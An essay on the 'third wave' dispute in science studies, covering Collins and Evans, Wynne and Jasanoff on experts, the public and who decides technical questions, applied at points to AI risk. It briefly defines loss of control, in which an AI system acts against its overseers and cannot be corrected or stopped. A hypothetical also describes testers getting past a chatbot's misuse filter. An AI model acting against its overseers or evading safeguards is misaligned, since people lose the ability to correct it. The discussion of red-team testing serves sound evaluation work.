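# Experts, the public and AI risk: the "third wave" dispute over who should decide technical questions

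## Why science studies came to argue about the limits of public participation

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social science of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. *What is STS?*, by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field's roots to the years between the world wars. The field's best-known early work is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which encouraged scholars to treat scientific facts as products of investigations shaped by social conditions. Some STS research examines how science works from the inside, such as what makes a fact credible or how a new discipline forms. Other research examines how science and technology affect the rest of society, and who should take part in decisions about them. Jasanoff (2016), in *The Floating Ampersand*, calls these two linked but separate lines of inquiry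 that share an abbreviation.

The "third wave" dispute began when two sociologists at Cardiff University, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, asked what the research on how science works implies for who should decide. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) focused on what they called technical decision-making in the public domain, meaning decisions that are partly technical and visibly concern the public, such as whether people should eat British beef, whether a country should prefer nuclear power to coal, or whether a village should accept a quarry. They wrote that putting such decisions to the widest democratic process risks paralysis, while relying on the best expert advice alone risks popular opposition. To explain how their field had arrived at this dilemma, they told its history as three waves.

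### The three waves

In the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, social analysts mostly tried to explain and reinforce the success of science without questioning its foundations. The sociologist Karl Mannheim had supplied a rationale for this in the 1930s, when he argued that sociology should not extend to natural science because the natural world was "timeless and static". A good scientific training entitled a person to speak with authority in their own field, and often in other people's fields too. Technical decisions were made from the top down, and hardly anyone could imagine an alternative.

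The second wave started in the early 1970s and, on Collins and Evans's account, was still under way when they wrote. Its sociologists argued that experiments, observations and theories do not by themselves end a scientific dispute. Collins explained one reason in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015). Suppose one laboratory reports an effect and another fails to find it. The failure counts against the effect only if the second laboratory did the experiment competently. But experimental skill is largely tacit, so nobody can write a complete checklist for it, and the two sides can argue about competence forever. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Something else has to end the argument, and outside interests can then influence the result. The historian Steven Shapin found a case in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where scientists arguing over phrenology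 saw features in the brain that matched their own positions in the city's politics.

Collins still thought science had value. He described it as a craft embedded in society, and thought it was a mistake to treat it as a logical machine. But the finding weakened a familiar argument, that decisions should be left to scientists because they have special access to the truth. If ordinary human judgement helps to settle a scientific dispute, other people can ask why their judgement should not count.

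Case studies also supported wider participation. A British scientific committee concluded that the herbicide 2,4,5-T was safe as long as users took the right precautions. Farm workers replied that those precautions were impossible in the conditions in which they sprayed it, so it was not safe. Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl disaster became the best-known case of this kind. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, a panel of residents heard the evidence for and against recombinant DNA research (work that joins genetic material from different organisms) and recommended that the city allow it, under conditions close to the national guidelines. The farm workers supplied a fact that the committee had missed, while the Cambridge residents weighed other people's evidence and lent the decision credibility. These are different reasons for wider participation, and Collins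 and Evans complained that second-wave writing made such reasons easy to confuse.

### The deficit model

Much of the case for public participation was an argument against the deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge. If that assumption is right, the way to reduce public opposition is to teach people, and giving opponents a say would only give power to the uninformed.

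Wynne named the deficit model in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) established this from one of Wynne's later footnotes. Wynne's own view was close to the opposite of the model. Writing about Chernobyl, he argued that people respond to risks rationally, drawing on their experience and on their judgement of whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. Someone who has seen an authority give false reassurance has a reason to doubt its next reassurance, and teaching them physics does not remove that reason.

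The evidence supports some of the criticism of the model. Collins and Evans cited an American survey in which 30 per cent of college graduates, and 24 per cent of people who considered themselves very informed about science, opposed research on embryonic stem cells. This shows that opposition doesn't always come from ignorance, but knowledge may still make some difference. An overview of survey research published in *Nature* in 1989 tentatively found that better-informed people tended to have more positive attitudes to science. Critics often blame the model on a 1985 report on public understanding of science by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, but Nerlich doubts that the report endorsed it. The report called for people to understand more science because, it said, informed decisions are likely to be better, but it didn't promise that the public would then make the "right"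 ones. Another passage, which a reader pointed out to Nerlich, comes closer to the model by linking support for basic research to knowledge of it. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) took a middle position. They thought the critics had identified a real common-sense belief among experts but had wrongly treated survey research as part of it.

Official bodies came to accept the criticism. In 2000 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee criticised the deficit model and recommended that direct dialogue with the public become a normal part of science-based policy-making. In *Science for society* (2026), the Royal Society calls this a pivotal moment for public engagement in Britain. When Collins and Evans published, a parliamentary committee and most of their colleagues already supported wider participation.

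### Legitimacy, extension and speed

Collins and Evans used the term "Problem of Legitimacy" for the loss of public acceptance that follows when certified experts alone decide. The public often objects to who employs the expert. In a British poll of March 2001, 65 per cent of people said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, against 20 per cent for government ministers, but trust in scientists fell substantially when the question linked them to government or industry. This pattern has lasted. The Royal Society reports that 87 per cent of the British public trust scientists who work for universities, and that fewer trust scientists in industry and government.

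Collins and Evans thought the second wave had solved this problem, at least in theory, by showing that technical decisions can and should draw on more people than certified experts. But it had not shown how far the right to take part should extend, a question they called the Problem of Extension. Collins told Physics Today that he had been reacting to analysts who used the idea of "lay expertise" to defend vaccine scares, as if folk wisdom were equal to scientific understanding. In 2002 British parents were turning away from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an alleged link with autism that almost no scientists supported.

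One of the paper's referees thought that nobody in STS believed in unlimited participation, and insisted that finding the boundaries of expertise negotiable has no connection with the idea that anyone should have a say. Collins and Evans answered in a note that without some criterion for expertise there is no way to rule anybody out, and that many readers had drawn that conclusion. The reply is logically fair but gives little historical evidence that scholars held this view. Their examples of public error include Greenpeace's campaign against the disposal of the Brent Spar oil platform, which rested on a scientific assessment that Greenpeace later admitted was incorrect, and the citizen groups that promoted laetrile, a supposed cancer cure. These cases show that campaigners can be wrong, but not that any scholar wanted to give them a vote on technical questions.

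Monetary policy is a better comparison for Collins and Evans. By 2002, most large economies had moved towards independent central banks, where a small group, mostly economists, sets interest rates to meet a target fixed by the government. Collins and Evans could see little pressure to replace Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, with something more participatory. If people accept an expert elite there, participation cannot be good simply because it curbs an elite, and its defenders need to explain why they want it in some cases and not others. A critic could reply that people may tolerate an unfair arrangement.

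Both Problems arise because politicians have to decide before scientists agree. Collins and Evans use the term "core-set" for the scientists who know a disputed question best, a group of perhaps a dozen whose own work bears directly on it. These scientists become certain slowly because they hear every counter-argument, while outsiders read condensed versions and become certain sooner. The public sees only the settled result of a dispute that stays private. When a dispute becomes public early, people who expected that kind of certainty see scientists contradicting each other and changing their minds.

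A government in this position can go wrong in two ways. It can claim a certainty that the scientists don't have, which creates a Problem of Legitimacy. Collins and Evans thought that politicians who did this caused much of the public anger over genetically modified food and BSE ("mad cow disease"). The government can instead concede that the experts disagree, but then anyone's opinion may look as good as theirs, which leads to the Problem of Extension.

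Defining an expert as whoever turns out to have been right does not help either, since that identifies the experts only after the decision. To avoid this difficulty, Collins and Evans propose a third wave, also called Studies of Expertise and Experience, which treats expertise as something real that people acquire through practice and that others can recognise long before the truth is known. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2019), a later chapter under the same title, describes a choice between the "right" decision, which may take half a century to identify, and the "best" decision, which takes the advice of the best experts available now. The proposal keeps the second wave's findings about how science works but limits expertise to people with relevant experience, whether or not they hold certificates. Everyone else keeps their rights as citizens, and a separate test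 divides the part of a decision that belongs to expertise from the part that belongs to politics. The result is sometimes more public involvement and sometimes less, which Collins and Evans consider a strength of the proposal.

### What the authors concede

Collins and Evans apologised in the paper to the scholars whose work they "caricature", and said their project depended on the broad sweep of ideas, not on historical accuracy. Their appendix mentions research by Ian Welsh showing that people opposed scientific authority even at the height of the first wave. It seems safest to read the waves as three attitudes to expertise, any of which a person might hold today, and to rely little on the dates.

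Their other concession, which matters more in practice, was that real disputes were still mostly about the Problem of Legitimacy, and that the most pressing work was usually to restrain certified experts who make judgements in secret. They saw Extension as an academic problem that might later become a practical one, and fifteen years on they thought it had. In *STS as science or politics?*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) argued that by showing how continuous science is with politics, STS had opened science to politics of all kinds, including populism and the radical right. They claimed a "resonance" between STS and post-truth politics but took no position on whether one had caused the other. They also recalled that in 2002 they had expected their colleagues to welcome their argument and had been wrong. Wynne replied to that argument, as did Jasanoff (2003) in *Breaking the Waves in Science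 Studies*, and both pressed the question of who decides what the experts are asked.

### Why the dispute bears on AI risk

AI risk here means the chance of serious harm from AI systems, which can arise in four ways. In misuse, a person uses a system to hurt others, for instance by breaking into computer networks. In an accident, a system fails at a job that someone gave it in good faith, as when a medical tool recommends the wrong dose. In loss of control, a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it. Finally, social and economic change can do harm even when every system works as its makers intended, for example if many people lose their work or a few firms gain great power. A laboratory test can reveal something about whether a model would help someone break into a network, but much less about jobs, which depend on what employers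 and governments do next.

Several groups claim a say over these risks, on different grounds. Developers built the systems and have inside knowledge of them. Outside evaluators test them and have less of a stake in the results. Legislators hold a mandate from voters, and members of the public will live with the consequences. The Royal Society reports that a 2025 survey found the British public very polarised over AI's benefits and risks. Both of Collins and Evans's Problems arise here. Much of the evidence about an unreleased model is held by the company that wants to sell it. This combines the secrecy they worried about with the kind of employer that lowers trust in scientists. Yet an opinion poll would be an odd way to settle whether a model can design a working cyberattack. The mismatch of speed is arguably worse than in their examples, since a company can release a model before either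 the legislature or the research has caught up.

Work on a particular question about AI risk therefore starts by dividing it into what expertise can address and what it cannot. The next steps are to find the people with the relevant expertise, judge how far they can settle their part, and find out what the public wants. The division comes first because nobody can pick the right experts before knowing what they are to answer. It has to be redone if people turn out to care about something that nobody put to the experts.

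## Separating the technical part of a decision from the political part

Much second-wave research treated "expert" as a label and studied who got it and which institutions gave it. Collins and Evans defended their claim that expertise is real by pointing to their own work. A sociologist who starts studying physicists knows too little to talk with them usefully, has to work hard to learn enough, and sometimes fails. If expertise were only a label, that effort would make no difference. The argument is informal and doesn't show that everyone with the label has the skill, but a working sociologist would find it awkward to deny.

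Collins and Evans judge expertise on a question by experience. In a dispute about gravitational waves, the members of the core-set hold the same degrees as many other physicists but differ from them in experience. If experience qualifies them, it should also qualify people without a degree whose experience bears on the question. Collins and Evans call these people experience-based experts, and their main example is the Cumbrian sheep farmers in Wynne's study. When fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the fells, the farmers knew things about how sheep and rainwater behave there that the government's scientists needed but were reluctant to learn from them.

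Collins and Evans conclude that people can have two separate rights in a decision. People with relevant expertise, certified or not, have a right to contribute to the technical phase, where people try to establish the facts. Citizens and others with a stake in the outcome have a right to take part in the political phase, where people decide what they prefer and what matters most. A scientist from another field has only the political right, so a distinguished geneticist counts as a member of the public when the question is whether a nuclear fuel container is safe. Such scientists learn about the disputed field from the same condensed accounts as everybody else, and Collins and Evans thought that the general authority scientists once enjoyed had often misled people and done damage.

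Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, explain that by "phases" they mean two aspects of one problem, although the word suggests that one comes first. Political concerns shape the technical questions, the answers go back to the people who must decide, and their decision may raise new questions. Higher stakes can change what someone should do about a small probability without changing the probability. In the paper's example, physicists have rejected the claim that strong bursts of gravitational waves exist, and someone then suggests that these bursts, combined with living near power lines, could cause cancer. The physicists have learned nothing new about the bursts, so they should think them as unlikely as before. A politician may still have reason to take the remote possibility more seriously, because people could die if the physicists are wrong.

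### Four contrasts, and the financiers who bought the farms

Collins and Evans list four differences between the phases.

| | Political phase | Technical phase |
|---|---|---|
| How politics enters | Openly, as a legitimate influence | Often hidden within the work, and nobody should invite it |
| What gives a right to take part | A stake in the outcome | Relevant skill or experience |
| Whether a survey or vote can represent people | Yes | No, because experts must respond to events as they arise |
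| Whether a proxy can stand in | Yes, for example a solicitor | No, because nobody can use another person's skill |

They explain the difference in rights with a thought experiment. Suppose that just before the Chernobyl explosion a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a private weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have owned the sheep and held much of the right to decide what happened to them, but only the farmers would have known about sheep. The government's scientists would have needed the farmers' advice as much as before, and would have had no technical reason to consult the financiers.

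The farmers would still have had some stake, since they would have lived and worked on the contaminated land. But the example shows that ownership and expertise can belong to different people, which is easy to miss when one person has both. A real farmer at a meeting with officials might explain where the sheep graze and then demand compensation. The scientists should use the explanation to correct their account of the problem. The demand is a claim on public money, and it would be just as strong if the farmer knew nothing about grazing.

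Surveys and proxies therefore work for the political part of a decision but generally not for the technical part. A pollster can find out how many owners want compensation, and an owner can send a solicitor to argue for it. Technical work keeps producing surprises, and someone with the skill has to be there to deal with them. If the farmers had filled in a questionnaire at the start, it would have covered only the questions the scientists had already thought of. Collins and colleagues make one exception in their 2016 paper, allowing an expert to send an equally expert substitute.

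### Why politics inside science doesn't license more of it

The first contrast looks hardest to defend, because second-wave sociologists, including Collins, had spent three decades finding politics inside technical work. Shapin's study of phrenology in nineteenth-century Edinburgh is perhaps the clearest case. If local politics affected what anatomists saw in the brain, it might seem more honest to admit this and let everyone's politics influence technical work.

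Collins and Evans answer that this confuses a description with a recommendation. Edinburgh politics did influence the scientists, but it would have been wrong for them to consult the city's politicians about the structure of the brain, because that would have biased the science. Collins and Evans draw a comparison with the courts, where people try to reduce outside pressures when researchers find that they affect verdicts, and nobody suggests adding more for the sake of openness. They call politics that enters scientific work unnoticed "intrinsic", and politics that people endorse as a proper influence "extrinsic". The Edinburgh study is evidence of intrinsic politics but does not support the extrinsic kind.

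An American dispute over a battery additive called AD-X2 is an example of extrinsic politics. Scientific advisers concluded that the additive, which went on sale in the mid-1940s, had no significant effect. Industrial and individual users lobbied against the finding until the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job. He got it back after scientists protested, and the product stayed on sale until the mid-1960s. The users were entitled to say what they wanted from a battery, but their lobbying had no bearing on whether the additive worked.

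The reasoning is sound, because the existence of an influence doesn't mean people should welcome it. But the Edinburgh case is an easy one, because a person's politics has no bearing on the shape of a brain. Values have a more legitimate role in other judgements, such as how much evidence of harm is enough to justify a warning. Collins and colleagues agree with the philosopher Heather Douglas that science can't be completely free of values. They still think scientists have a duty to try to keep political influence out of their technical judgements, and to try harder when they notice it.

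### Two crashes and a vaccine

Collins and Evans looked for cases where the public should have done less of the judging, because if every analysis recommended more participation, readers could suspect them of choosing that conclusion for political reasons. They found two cases, both from 1984.

On 17 July, in Leicestershire, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, crashed a speeding train into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel around the country. People watched from grandstands and on television. The flask survived intact, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told viewers, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything". Other specialists noticed that the flask might not have survived a real crash, because of two details that spectators had no way of knowing were important. There were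 no rails beyond the point of impact, and rails might have pierced the flask. The board had also removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, and wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

On 1 December, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration flew a remotely controlled Boeing 720 into the ground. It carried 75 dummies and a full load of anti-misting kerosene, a fuel meant to reduce the fires that kill people after otherwise survivable crashes. Fire destroyed almost the whole aircraft, and the newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists were less sure. The crash had been more severe than planned because a steel pylon had entered one of the engines. The fire was also much less severe than it looked. Some passengers could have escaped, and a lot of fuel remained unburned and had helped to cool the flames at first.

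The spectators saw a success and then a failure, and each proved less than it seemed to. In both cases Collins and Evans wanted a narrower group of judges. They would have included representatives of environmental and safety groups, provided those representatives were experts.

These examples show how little a person can learn by watching a test without knowing how the testers set it up, but they are weaker examples of too much public participation. Citizens had not asked to judge the flask. The board invited them to, and Collins and Evans themselves thought the invitation seemed designed to serve political ends. They also noted that the public apparently found Marshall unconvincing, which was reasonable given that the board had designed the test of its own product. The flask case most needed independent specialists to examine the set-up and publish their findings before anyone drew a conclusion.

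The dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is a harder case because the public did demand a say. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025) describes parents who saw signs of autism in their child shortly after the injection and became convinced that the vaccine was responsible. Epidemiologists, who study disease across whole populations, found no detectable increase in autism in countries that had adopted the vaccine. Children receive it at about the age when signs of autism often become noticeable, so in a large population many parents will see one follow the other by coincidence. Although the parents knew their own children better than any scientist did, they could not tell from that knowledge whether vaccinated children develop autism more often than others. The sheep farmers' experience, by contrast, bore directly on the question in dispute.

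Parents still had a political claim, since a government has to decide whether vaccination should be compulsory and how to treat families who refuse. Those decisions depend on how people weigh individual choice against the protection of other children. They would also be very different if the vaccine did cause autism, which was a question for epidemiologists.

Collins and his co-authors also accuse colleagues in STS, led by Jasanoff and Wynne, of ending up in support of the parents who believed in the link, and of never publicly reconsidering. They base this account on their own experience of meetings. Evans's notes from a workshop at Lancaster in March 2008 record Wynne and the philosopher Jerry Ravetz saying that worried parents were asking "relevant questions" which others had unreasonably dismissed. But someone can think a question relevant and still accept the epidemiologists' answer.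 Under Collins and Evans's own division, citizens are entitled to ask for an investigation. The evidence about Jasanoff is thinner, because the passage Collins and his co-authors quote comes from a later talk about the political authority of expert institutions and doesn't mention the vaccine.

In a 2013 interview with the Nordic Journal of Science and Technology Studies (NJSTS), Wynne complained that hostile critics had attributed to his field the "stupid idea" that people can believe whatever they want. The Lancaster remark is not enough to show that he accepted this idea about vaccines.

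### What policy-makers may do with expert advice

After specialists answer a technical question, a government still has to decide what to do. Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010), in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, recommend that people ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and give the answers the widest possible exposure, before making "what is always a political decision". They reject both populism and technocracy, in which the experts' answer would decide the policy.

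In 2016, Collins and colleagues restated this as a rule. Policy-makers may refuse expert advice, because in a democracy the political phase has priority, but they may not misrepresent what the experts think or how strongly the experts agree.

Their main example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa held back antiretroviral drugs, the standard treatment for HIV, and justified this by citing a scientific controversy over them. People argued about the drugs on the internet, but the relevant scientists strongly agreed that they worked and were safe. Collins told NJSTS that Mbeki could properly have said that scientists agreed the drugs were safe, but that South Africa would not use them because it could not afford them, did not want to depend on Western drug companies, and did not want the world to see it as a diseased and promiscuous society. Many people would find those reasons appalling.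 Voters could have judged them at the next election, but could not hold him responsible for a supposed scientific controversy.

The rule also forbids overstating how far experts agree. Collins and colleagues accuse Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan of often acting as if economists agreed on their favoured policies, when economists did not. They reason similarly about the campaigners who opposed sinking the Brent Spar oil platform. By their account, all sides in the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological harm than dismantling it on land. Some opponents may have cared mainly about keeping the sea pure, and would have objected even if sunken platforms turned out to help fish. Collins and colleagues consider this a legitimate political aim, as long as nobody presents it as a finding about pollution.

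In *Expertise in Political Contexts*, Caudill (2020) approaches the division from a legal perspective and sees it partly as a guard against hidden political agendas. He describes how White House officials under Donald Trump stopped a State Department intelligence employee from submitting written testimony that climate change could be "possibly catastrophic". Anonymous officials said the testimony's account of climate science did not match the administration's position. Under the rule, the administration was free to reject climate policy and say why, but not to suppress the scientific account.

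Someone has to say what the consensus is. Collins and colleagues propose a panel called "The Owls", made up of specialists in the field and social scientists who understand how science works. It would report how far the experts agree, and how strongly. This would have helped in South Africa, where a social scientist who knew the research of the late 1990s could have told the public that the controversy was not a real one. The panel would help less where experts only partly agree. A government could also choose panellists who would give the answer it wants, so the panel would need some protection from the government it is supposed to check.

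### Who sets the question, and who chooses the experts

In 2002, Collins and Evans briefly mentioned that the questions scientists receive may not match the public's concerns. The 2016 paper treats this problem more carefully by separating two tasks.

The first task, political framing, is to decide what the problem is and which concerns come first. A government might treat the same pollution as a matter of public health or of jobs. Every citizen may take part in this task, and Collins and colleagues quote Wynne approvingly on that point. The second task, technical formulation, is to work out which kinds of expertise the problem requires once it has been politically framed. Collins and colleagues give this task to technical experts, with help from social scientists who study expertise.

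Collins and colleagues illustrate this with the sheep. The government's scientists formulated their problem roughly as one about the half-lives of radioactive isotopes (how quickly they decay) and how the isotopes interact with soil and vegetation, and a farmer has nothing to add to that. If the scientists had formulated it as a problem about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, they would have needed the farmers from the start. Everyone wanted safe sheep as soon as possible, so Collins and colleagues call leaving the farmers out a technical mistake. They add in a note that it would have been a political act if officials had done so in order to run down farming and promote tourism.

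This distinction is useful because it shows that a decision can go wrong even when every answer is correct and everybody agrees on the goal. But it gives a lot of power to the people who formulate the questions. Collins and colleagues admit that experts have often drawn the boundary in their own favour, and that it sometimes takes determined political action to make them redraw it. In their reading, AIDS activists in the 1980s and 1990s used political pressure to bring about a better technical formulation of how to test treatments.

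Wynne would not leave the second task to experts. He told NJSTS that scientific committees should not decide alone which factors are relevant to a risk, because this is a democratic issue that science should inform but not determine. Wynne (2008) had also argued that researchers needed to examine more critically what passes for "science" in such disputes. He and Collins therefore agree that citizens should help choose the problem, but they disagree about who decides which factors are relevant to it. The sheep case supports each of them to some extent. Seeing that grazing mattered took technical knowledge, but the people with official authority over the technical question missed it.

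### The preference underneath the argument

All of this assumes that specialists ought to judge what is true in their own field, and Collins and Evans don't claim to prove this. They observe that members of Western scientific society take it for granted that only people with the right equipment or theoretical knowledge should settle a dispute about gravitational waves. They say of such a society, "this is the kind of society we like", and add that they would want to fight any politician who tried to take the right to settle such disputes away from scientists.

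Some such preference may be unavoidable, because facts about how science works do not by themselves determine how anyone should behave. A commentator on the paper nevertheless drew an awkward comparison with Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which was on show at the Tate Gallery in London and which most people felt entitled to judge. If only trained physicists may judge physics, should only trained gallery-goers judge the bed? Collins and Evans replied that artists make art for other people to experience, which gives the audience some authority, whereas scientists do not work for an audience in the same way. This reply is plausible, and it is more than a preference because it gives a reason that someone with different tastes could consider.

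One of the two remaining weaknesses is that the preference doesn't determine which fields deserve this treatment. Expert astrologers have a skill that outsiders can't imitate, but Collins and Evans exclude them because their knowledge is not continuous with that of the scientists in the core-set. Collins and Evans concede that they have almost nothing else to say about the choice. This criterion may be good enough for astrology, but it helps less with a young field whose methods are still in dispute.

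The other weakness is that the preference has a limited scope. Collins and Evans state it for esoteric science, such as the physics of gravitational waves, and say that it doesn't simply carry over to science that directly affects the public. Almost all the cases people fight about, including the flask and the vaccine, are of this second kind, so the division between the technical and political parts of those decisions needs some other justification.

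The crash tests suggest a reason to listen to experts that doesn't depend on loyalty to Western science. A viewer who only wants to know whether the flask is safe still has reason to listen to someone who knows what the missing rails would have done. People who have worked on a question have usually met more of the ways to get it wrong. This is a practical argument for consulting them, and its strength depends on their record. Collins prefers not to rest his case on it. He told NJSTS that the sociologist Robert Merton valued the norms of science because they were so effective, while he and Evans value them as good in themselves. By 2025 he and his co-authors had added a political reason, that science as an institution can act as a check on leaders who define the truth to suit themselves.

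Both reasons have some force, but the practical one seems safer for deciding who should answer a particular question. It can persuade people who don't share the preference for a certain kind of society, and it gives them grounds to stop deferring when specialists have no record of getting similar questions right. Liking that kind of society won't make those specialists' answers reliable.

### A safeguard on an AI model

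Suppose a company has built a chatbot that could help a criminal break into computer networks, and has added a filter to block requests for such help. Two questions come up before release: does the filter work, and is the remaining risk acceptable?

The first question belongs mostly to the technical phase. Someone has to attack the filter, see what gets through, and change tactics when an attack fails. A survey of users can't do this, and neither can a famous AI researcher who has never tested a filter. A self-taught hacker without a degree might do it very well. The company's shareholders and the hospitals whose networks might come under attack have a large stake in the answer, but that doesn't help them find it.

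Suppose the testers get past the filter in one attempt out of every thousand. They can say how confident they are in that figure and how much damage a successful request could do. Whether the company should release the chatbot also depends on how much its benefits are worth and who should bear the losses if an attack succeeds, which the tests can't settle. A company that announces "our tests show the model is safe" has made those judgments while appearing only to report test results. A regulator could accept the testers' figure and either forbid or allow the release, as long as it reported the figure accurately and took responsibility for the choice.

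Even the first question is only partly technical, because before the testers can begin, someone has to tell them which kinds of misuse the filter should stop and how skilled an attacker it should withstand.

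## The objection that the question itself is political

Brian Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff think much of the politics of a technical decision lies in choosing the question, such as what the chatbot's testers should look for. They think Collins and Evans gave such choices too little attention by concentrating on who is competent to answer. If Wynne and Jasanoff are right, a government can get a correct answer from the right experts and still not have dealt with what people were worried about.

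Wynne (2003) replied to Collins and Evans in *Seasick on the Third Wave*, arguing that citizens' concerns legitimately differ from those of experts, and that every citizen may in principle help decide what a public issue is about. The subtitle names his target as "the hegemony of propositionalism", his term for reducing a public issue to questions about what is the case, such as how likely a nuclear power station is to explode. Wynne (2008) defended the same position in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* against Darrin Durant, who had worked through at least thirteen of Wynne's publications.

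### What Wynne says he was claiming

Collins and Evans worried that recognising lay knowledge, as Wynne proposed, would let almost anyone into technical discussions. Wynne says lay expertise was never his main subject. He accepts that scientists know more than other people about the technical questions they have trained for, and complains in a note that he should not have to say so. His claims about public knowledge are fairly modest. He says that people know more than experts think, and that they know some relevant things better than the experts.

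The philosopher Martin Kusch had also read Wynne as a populist. Wynne had written that every democratic citizen may legitimately contest what expert institutions do, and Kusch took this to mean that every citizen is qualified to deliberate on the health risks of genetically modified crops. Wynne answered that he had meant the earlier task of deciding which issues to address. He denies that all citizens are qualified to negotiate specialist knowledge. So Wynne also limits participation, and for propositional questions his limit is close to the one Collins and Evans draw.

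Wynne objects that knowledge can fail in two ways and that Collins and Evans notice only one. A finding may lack evidence, or it may be well supported but have little bearing on what is at stake. In his example, a government that puts long-term environmental sustainability first may need broad studies of many interacting factors, even though these are less precise than studies that leave factors out. A precise study of one factor might be easier to defend but less useful to this government, which could not decide between the two kinds of study by collecting more data.

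Wynne also extends his earlier point about trust. People who live near a nuclear plant can't inspect the reactor, so they have to rely on its operator and regulator. He says that public concerns about risk are always also concerns about this kind of dependence. He adds that people have good reason to want to know who owns and controls science and where it is heading, as well as what it has found.

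"Always" is too strong, because the parents' worry in the MMR dispute was about a propositional question with an answer. Distrust of officials may have made the worry harder to dispel. But a researcher who told those parents that they were really concerned about institutions would be deciding for them what they meant, which is what Wynne accuses officials of doing. His case studies make it likely that dissent is often about more than the facts, but finding out what a particular group objects to requires asking its members.

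### How a "risk issue" brings back the deficit model

By the time Wynne wrote, official bodies had spent years renouncing the deficit model, but he thought they kept reinventing it. In his words, "the deficit model is dead—Long live the deficit model!" He traces this to the habit of calling something a "risk issue" when it involves much besides risk. Officials who use that name assume that people's concerns are about risk. If specialists then find the risk low and people still object, the only explanation left is that the public has misunderstood or rejected the science. Calling it a risk issue thus leads officials to think badly of the public even if they did not at the start.

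Wynne's main example is GM crops, which policy-makers insisted on treating as a matter of scientific risk. They later accepted that people also had ethical concerns, but Wynne thinks they dismissed them. They treated the objection that scientists were "playing God" as a private matter, for shoppers to settle by reading labels. Other people objected that institutions exaggerated how well they could foresee and control the consequences. Officials treated that complaint as a request for more risk assessment and sent it back to the scientists. They ignored the complaint that the crops brought few benefits and that nobody had debated them. Regulators traditionally took a company's wish to sell a product as enough proof that society might benefit from it. Wynne points to a 2007 report from the British government's advisers on GM releases as a partial exception.

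The labels are the best example of his point. They help a shopper who doesn't want to eat GM food, but not someone who doesn't want the country's farming to depend on GM seed, because no purchase can express an objection to a collective choice.

It is less clear that the word "risk" itself causes the problem. *Risk and rationality revisited* (MacGillivray and Pidgeon, 2017) examines whether a "risk framing" can narrow an environmental problem in a way that shuts the public out. An assessor could count lost livelihoods or dependence on a single supplier as risks, depending on their instructions, and an official can call something a risk issue without believing that it is nothing else. Wynne's argument is strongest where a risk assessment is the only stage at which an objection can change the outcome. People whose objections are not about safety then have to express them as claims about safety,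 and they will often lose as a result.

Wynne sometimes takes this argument far beyond his evidence. In a long note, he draws on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's work on states of emergency and finds "fundamental elements of identity" between this refusal to recognise citizens' concerns and the denial of moral recognition in the Nazi camps, though he grants that the refusal is nowhere near as deliberate or violent. The comparison doesn't help anyone see what a ministry does wrong when it gives its scientific committee too narrow a question, or how to correct it.

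### Are citizens more thoughtful than scientists?

Durant objected to a different part of Wynne's work. Durant (2008) argued in *Accounting for expertise* that scholars of public understanding of science had stopped describing the public as ignorant, but had begun to describe experts as "unreflexive", meaning unable to examine their own assumptions. They described ordinary people, by contrast, as examining theirs all the time. If this is accurate, Wynne had replaced an unflattering stereotype of the public with one of scientists.

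Wynne replied that he had never meant that scientists and citizens were different kinds of people. In the disputes he studied, the scientists were advising or speaking for authorities, and the citizens had little power. He thinks, and had earlier written in a footnote, that people examine their own position less as their power grows. A farmer near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria told him he was torn over whether to blame the plant for contaminating the fells, because his brother worked there but his farming friends from further away were sure it was responsible. The farmer could not end this conflict by denying it, as a powerful institution often can. Wynne also thinks scientists question themselves much more when they do research than when they lend their authority to a policy. Researchers work in many competing specialities and move between them, so somebody usually has a motive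 to challenge what everyone else takes for granted.

This is a fair answer to the charge that he stereotypes scientists, though it rests on cases he selected and interpreted himself. It is also awkward for his argument, because if reflection declines with power, large campaign organisations should be prone to the same complacency as ministries. Nobody should then assume that they have thought harder about an issue than the officials they oppose.

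Durant also noticed a tension in how Wynne describes the public, which Wynne accepted as important. Wynne sometimes describes people as constantly reflecting on themselves, and sometimes as following whatever norms surround them. He answered that everyone does some of both, because social life would be impossible if people went back to first principles every time, and that the balance depends on circumstances.

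None of this undermines citizens' right to help choose the question. Voters don't have to show that they are more thoughtful than civil servants before they vote. Wynne's case for participation is safer if it rests on that right, because it doesn't then depend on whether citizens judge their own assumptions better than experts do.

### How institutions shape what experts know

In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), a reply to Collins and Evans, Jasanoff disputed their conclusion and rejected their history of three waves. She argued that institutions help to make expertise, and she wanted public participation to test the questions that experts receive. *Technologies of Humility*, another 2003 essay by Jasanoff, describes changes in what governments wanted from science, whereas Collins and Evans describe changes in what sociologists thought about it.

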